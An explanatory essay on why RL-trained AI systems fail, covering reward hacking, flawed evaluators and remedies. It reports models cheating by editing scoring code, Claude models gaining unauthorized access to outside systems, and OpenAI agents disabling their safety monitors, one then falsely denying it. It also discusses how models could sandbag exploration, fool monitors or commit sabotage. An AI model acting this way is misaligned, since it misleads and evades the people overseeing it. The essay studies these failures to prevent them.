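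For motives, it is therefore usually safer to use the monitor's verdict to decide when to investigate a training run than to include it in the reward. If developers instead discard every suspicious sample, the remaining samples favour models whose bad reasoning is harder to notice. Developers can still shape reasoning with good worked examples before reinforcement learning starts, and can choose prompts that do not lead the model to think about cheating.

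## What better reward models can and cannot fix

Better reward models would prevent some of the failures that developers see in current models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the AI safety institute MIRI, describes one such case at OpenAI. A reward model there gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to comparable replies that did not. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, and their replies were then used to train new models, which mentioned creatures excessively. A reward model without that bias would have avoided the problem.

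### Cheating that flawed rewards can teach

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, describes more serious cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 and other leading models sometimes raised their scores by changing the scoring code or looking up the stored answer. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a collection of tasks called HCAST. It cheated more than 43 times as often on another collection, RE-Bench, including in every run of one task. One possible reason is that the models could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench.

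o3 could apparently recognize that it was cheating. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, it answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat did not make it cheat less. According to MIRI's figures, o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer intended, a difference that may be chance.

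The models were not trained on METR's scores, so their cheating is only indirect evidence about the rewards used in training. METR infers that the models learned to cheat during training, where cheating on similar tasks had earned reward. Anthropic tested this more directly in a study published in November 2025. It gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own production training that were vulnerable to those cheats. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways too. Inoculation prompting later reduced this wider misbehavior.

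When a monitor catches a model cheating, METR recommends fixing the scoring code instead of punishing the model. Punishment leaves the reward in place for any cheating the monitor misses, whereas fixing the code removes the benefit of cheating that way.

### Random and exploitable errors

An evaluator can make many errors and still train a good policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic evaluators and concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than their frequency.

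Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that a wrong answer receives a reward of 1, and $\rho^-$ the probability that a right answer receives 0. If the errors are otherwise random, the average reward for right answers exceeds the average for wrong ones by

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If the evaluator accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the average reward is 0.1 for wrong answers and 0.8 for right ones, so $J$, the difference, is 0.7. Learning is slower than with a perfect evaluator, but it should still go in the right direction as long as $J$ is positive. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so tolerance for wrong rewards varies between models.

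Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more harmful. When researchers made an evaluator accept any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. In another experiment, a language model judge tended to approve replies that introduced reasoning but gave none, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

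An evaluator that does well before training may also get worse during it. One evaluator rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### Seven flawed evaluators compared with an exact one

Researchers usually cannot tell how far a reward has strayed from the ground truth, because they have no exact score to compare it with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) had an exact score. It used the same kind of authorization program as the group's other study, and a 4-billion-parameter model had to explain a decision by citing the facts about the request that were responsible for it.

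The exact evaluator found every minimal set of facts that guaranteed the decision. It then combined precision $P$, the share of cited facts that belong to at least one of these sets, with recall $R$, the largest share of any one set that the model cited:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the only minimal set contains three facts. Citing only those three facts gives a score of 1. Citing them along with five others gives a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, for a score of about 0.55. The evaluator also deducted points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

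The researchers trained the model for 150 steps in each run, using either this evaluator or one of seven kinds of flawed evaluator. The exact evaluator scored every output in every run, but its scores affected training only in its own runs. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Evaluator used in training | Flaw | Exact score afterwards |
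|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the facts guarantee the decision, ignoring unnecessary ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Uses $R$ without $P$ | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Ignores the cited facts | 0.714 |
| Random noise, 5% | Misreads whether the model cited each fact 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
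| Random noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses some related facts | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | Relies on a language model to identify the cited facts | 0.865 |

Under the sufficiency evaluator, the model learned to pad its explanations. The average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The sufficiency score reached 0.940 on new problems while the exact score fell.

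The decision-only evaluator failed because nearly every reply stated the right decision. The replies in a group therefore usually had equal rewards, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The rewards were correct about the decisions, but the model could improve only if the evaluator also scored the reasons.

Some large scoring errors did not harm training. The evaluator with outdated rules scored explanations 0.3 to 0.4 too low by the end of training, yet models trained on its scores did about as well as those trained on exact scores. This can happen because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. If an evaluator gives each output $a r+b$ instead of the correct score $r$, with $a$ positive, the subtraction removes $b$ and the division removes $a$, so the advantages are the same as with correct scores.

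Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured selection error, the probability that an evaluator scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. It was 50.4% for the decision-only evaluator, 20.8% for sufficiency and 3.0% for coarse categories. In their original set of runs, the loss of exact score compared with exact training was roughly

$$\beta\,s\,u$$

where $s$ is the selection error on the training tasks and $u$ is the share of steps in which rewards within a group differed. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for evaluators that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. One likely reason is that generous errors can reward a bad habit that the policy is able to adopt, while harsh ones mostly waste good examples.

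The researchers then repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. Sufficiency training lowered the exact score in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested explained the difference. The study is good evidence about which flaws are dangerous, at least for small models on this narrow task, but its formula cannot predict the damage elsewhere.

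### How to find the cause of a failure

Few developers can score a whole training run exactly, but many can rescore a sample of its saved outputs more accurately, using experts or a fuller set of software tests. If the outputs within each group keep the same order, the original scores are probably not the cause of the failure. This evidence is weaker if both evaluations miss the same errors, such as subtle bugs.

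A change in the order suggests that the evaluator may be at fault but does not prove it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, gaps in software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had almost no effect on accuracy on new problems. The strongest check is to retrain with the better evaluator and change nothing else.

Measuring pass@k for large $k$ before training shows whether the starting model ever produces the good behaviour. If it almost never does, training will have little to reinforce. If the starting model succeeds within many attempts and the trained model does not, training has probably lost a rare solution. Someone should read the successful answers, since a model can also reach them by guessing or from memory.

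Reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs among the outputs that the policy is likely to produce, shows whether the model had anything to learn from. If every sample in a group fails, the model either rarely finds the behaviour or cannot carry it out. If every sample succeeds, the model may have mastered the task, or the evaluator may be missing differences that matter, as the decision-only evaluator did. Rescoring the samples can distinguish these two explanations. If the variance is small but not zero, learning may be slow even when the reward ranks the outputs perfectly, as Razin and colleagues proved. Scores that separate the outputs more widely should help.

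Briefly training a model on demonstrations tests whether it is able to do a task. This test showed that Qwen3-4B could do the earlier authorization task, even though reinforcement learning had not found a good policy. If several kinds of tuning fail on a smaller model and a larger model succeeds with the same examples, the smaller model probably lacks the ability.

To test whether a failure comes from situations missing in training, developers can vary one feature that stayed fixed, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun, while keeping the scoring rule the same. If training on a few varied examples removes the failure, the training distribution was at least part of the cause. A model that skilfully does something else in the new situations has probably learned an unintended goal, while one that flounders probably lacks a skill.

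More than one test can give a positive result, because a failure can have more than one cause. Go programs misjudged rings of stones partly because few training games contained them and partly because of the network's design, so changing either the training games or the design reduced the failures.

### Two incidents with unsettled causes

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic looked for a root cause in that model's training but did not find a definitive one.

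An inability to recognize a real system probably doesn't explain the incident. Anthropic showed the outputs from the incident to other copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system than the original model had been during the incident.

Flawed training tasks may have contributed. In some computer-use tasks, a fault made the intended solution unavailable, and models invented data or bypassed restrictions, sometimes reasoning that this was acceptable in a simulation. This happened in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. Anthropic also tested nine models in a simulation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. The eight production models never carried out the attack, but the ninth, which Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit rewards, did so in 38% of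 runs.

However, milder forms of the biased reasoning did not become more common during training. They appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the rewards did not directly encourage such reasoning.

Situations missing from training are also a plausible cause. Many of Claude's training tasks are simulations, so a model that assumed it was in one was usually right. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they were uncertain. If so, the habit could have formed under correct rewards and done harm only when the assumption was false. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

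In one experiment, different training reduced the problem. Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's reinforcement learning from a midway point, with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some tasks of this kind can't be completed legitimately, and the model earns a reward only for stopping. Average biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased. The released model scored 4.1. But the added tasks introduced both new situations and new rewards, so the result doesn't show whether the original scores were wrong. Anthropic could separate the two effects by training once on the old tasks with corrected scores, and once with the old scores unchanged and the new tasks added.

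Rescoring would need an evaluator that the model's reasoning cannot mislead. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Less public evidence is available about two cases that OpenAI reported in October 2026. In both, agents disabled or weakened their safety monitoring during internal programming jobs. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent was told not to send messages on a workplace chat application, and it switched off security alerts. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions overzealously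 or tended to evade monitoring.

A better evaluator would help if training rewarded finished jobs regardless of what happened to the monitoring, but not if no training job had ever brought a routine instruction into conflict with monitoring, because it would only score the existing jobs more accurately. The false denial may have been a lie, or the agent may have lost track of what it had done. OpenAI had already found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

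Varying the instructions would help distinguish these explanations. When the restriction on messages is absent, an agent that was only trying to obey it should leave the alerts on, while one that tends to evade monitoring should sometimes still switch them off. OpenAI could also search its training records for similar actions and check how its evaluators scored them.

### When a good reward would be enough

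In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which a good reward would solve most of the problem. Christiano called a setting low-stakes if only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters, because no small number of decisions can do much harm. The argument needs four premises:

1. The reward correctly measures how good each decision is, including its later consequences.
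2. The harm that the system can do before developers retrain it is small compared with everything at stake.
3. Developers keep scoring the system's new decisions and retraining it, and the system cannot corrupt this process.
4. The training algorithm learns from the new data almost as well as the best policy it could find.

If these premises hold, developers do not have to anticipate every unusual situation. The system may handle a new one badly for a while, but its mistakes become training data and it adapts.

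To make this precise, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves well from then on. If $y_t$ is the system's actual output and $y_t^*$ is the output of a well-behaved system, the total loss over $T$ decisions is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big]$$

Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome, and $k$ the number of decisions before the system can learn from a mistake. Christiano's target is a total loss over $T$ decisions that grows no faster than $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per decision shrinks as $T$ increases. If $\rho$ is 1, $k$ is 10 and the total loss is exactly $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, the average is 0.1 after 10,000 decisions and 0.01 after a million.

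The fourth premise is hard to establish for neural networks. Mathematicians have proved such limits for convex problems, where following the slope downhill leads to the best solution, but training a neural network is not convex. Christiano expects similar behaviour in practice. The argument also requires that the system sometimes try different outputs at random. It compares the system only with policies that training can find, so it does not guarantee a good policy if training can't find one.

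Some important cases do not meet the premises about limited harm and retraining. In the version of Tree Gridworld where trees could not regrow on empty land, the agent kept learning, but it had already destroyed its source of reward. One of the Claude incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, so it could not correct the problem promptly. The OpenAI agents that weakened their monitoring interfered with one of the ways developers find mistakes to correct.

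A good reward is still necessary when the stakes are low. Christiano warned that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which people understood well enough to score correctly.

### A safety case based on debate

Debate is a proposed way of scoring answers that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need, besides this training, to show that the resulting system is safe. Its example is an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results.

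The developer must first show that training has made the agent good at debating. Ideally, neither debater could do much better by changing its policy. But a model might deliberately avoid a strong argument so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. So the developer also needs evidence that the models are not missing high rewards this way.

Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust evidence of this kind. One of their suggestions is to draw many answers from a trusted model and use the best score to estimate how much reward the agent should have been able to find. Another is to freeze one debater and train the other further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it was not exploration hacking.

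Good debating must also lead to correct answers, which depends on the quality of the evaluator. It may not do so if judges have consistent biases. Another danger is an obfuscated argument, which is false but so complicated that neither debater can find the flaw in a reasonable time. Researchers hope a new form of debate will make such arguments a losing strategy.

The third claim is that the agent's error rate will stay low once people use it. The developer relies on continually training the agent through debates about its actual answers and actions, because good performance in earlier debates does not guarantee honesty in new situations.

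Finally, the agent's remaining errors must be tolerable. In the proposed setting, the agent works in an offline data centre that developers reset between research tasks, and effective sabotage would require many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per task, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more bad actions in a given task is roughly one in ten million. But the average is also 0.1% if every action is bad in one task out of a thousand and none are bad in the rest. The error rate therefore has to stay low within each task, not just on average over many tasks.

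Only the second of these claims is mainly about the accuracy of the reward. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They consider the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap, and add that such guarantees are much more useful when developers trust the reward, because exploring more under a bad reward may not improve the outcome.

### Are reward and generalization separate problems?

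Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, finding a reward that expresses what the developers intend, and inner alignment, making the system pursue that intention in new situations. The division fits some failures well. Correcting the score would have helped with the outer failure in CoastRunners, and moving the coin during training helped with the inner failure in CoinRun.

Turner objects to using this division as a research plan because it leads researchers to look for a reward that would be safe to maximize in every situation, and then for a way to make a system care about exactly that reward. Turner considers both tasks harder than necessary. If a reward is a tool for strengthening useful computations, it does not have to express everything the designers want, and a system can turn out well without adopting the reward as its goal.

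Several experiments support this view of what rewards do. A dense reward that gave a wrong answer more than half marks taught a model to solve an AIME problem far better than an accurate sparse reward did. In the experiment with honest programs, the same examples increased or reduced cheating depending on the prompt they were paired with in training. In both cases, you could not have predicted the result just from how accurately the scores reflected what the designers wanted.

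But Turner's approach requires developers to predict which computations a reward will strengthen, and they can do this only in simple settings. Brown and Young's model predicts preferences among coloured shapes in a maze, but no comparable method exists for predicting a large language model's motives. A reward model's accuracy in unusual situations also becomes important when developers add those situations to training.

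Christiano also finds the terms outer and inner alignment too imprecise to define good research problems, and separates low-stakes decisions from potential catastrophes instead. The outer/inner distinction is most useful for asking whether better scores would have prevented a particular failure or whether the model needed different situations in training. It still leaves out failures of exploration, of the update and of ability, which can occur even when the reward is good and the situations are familiar.

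### Which remedies help with which failures

The table shows which changes to training are likely to help with each cause of failure. "Broader training" means adding different tasks or situations.

| Cause | More accurate scores | Denser scores | Broader training | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator rewards bad outputs | Yes | Only if they are also accurate | Rarely | Removing exploitable tasks |
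| The policy never samples the good behaviour | No | Yes, if they contain outside knowledge | Yes, with easier related tasks | Hints or demonstrations |
| Sampled outputs have nearly equal scores | Not if the ranking is already right | Yes, if they separate the outputs | Sometimes | Prompts on which results vary |
| The update loses rare solutions or distorts the score | No | No | Little | Larger groups, different weighting, matching software |
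| Training omits important situations | No | No | Yes | A network that generalizes better |
| The model lacks the ability | No | No | No | A larger network, memory or better observations |
| An unintended goal earns the same reward | No | Rarely | Yes, if someone can score the deciding cases | Asking a person to choose between possible goals |
| Bad reasoning precedes right answers | Only if the score covers the reasoning | Yes in mathematics, but risky for hidden motives | Uncertain | Good worked examples and suitable prompts |

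Accurate scoring and broader training often depend on each other. Any finished game of Go can be scored by the rules, so developers could train KataGo against every new attack, although retrained adversaries kept finding others. Adding new cases doesn't help when people cannot judge them. If code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, training on the engineer's ratings would reinforce the engineer's mistakes. A better evaluator could help in such cases even if every earlier reward was correct, because developers could then train on cases that they cannot score today.
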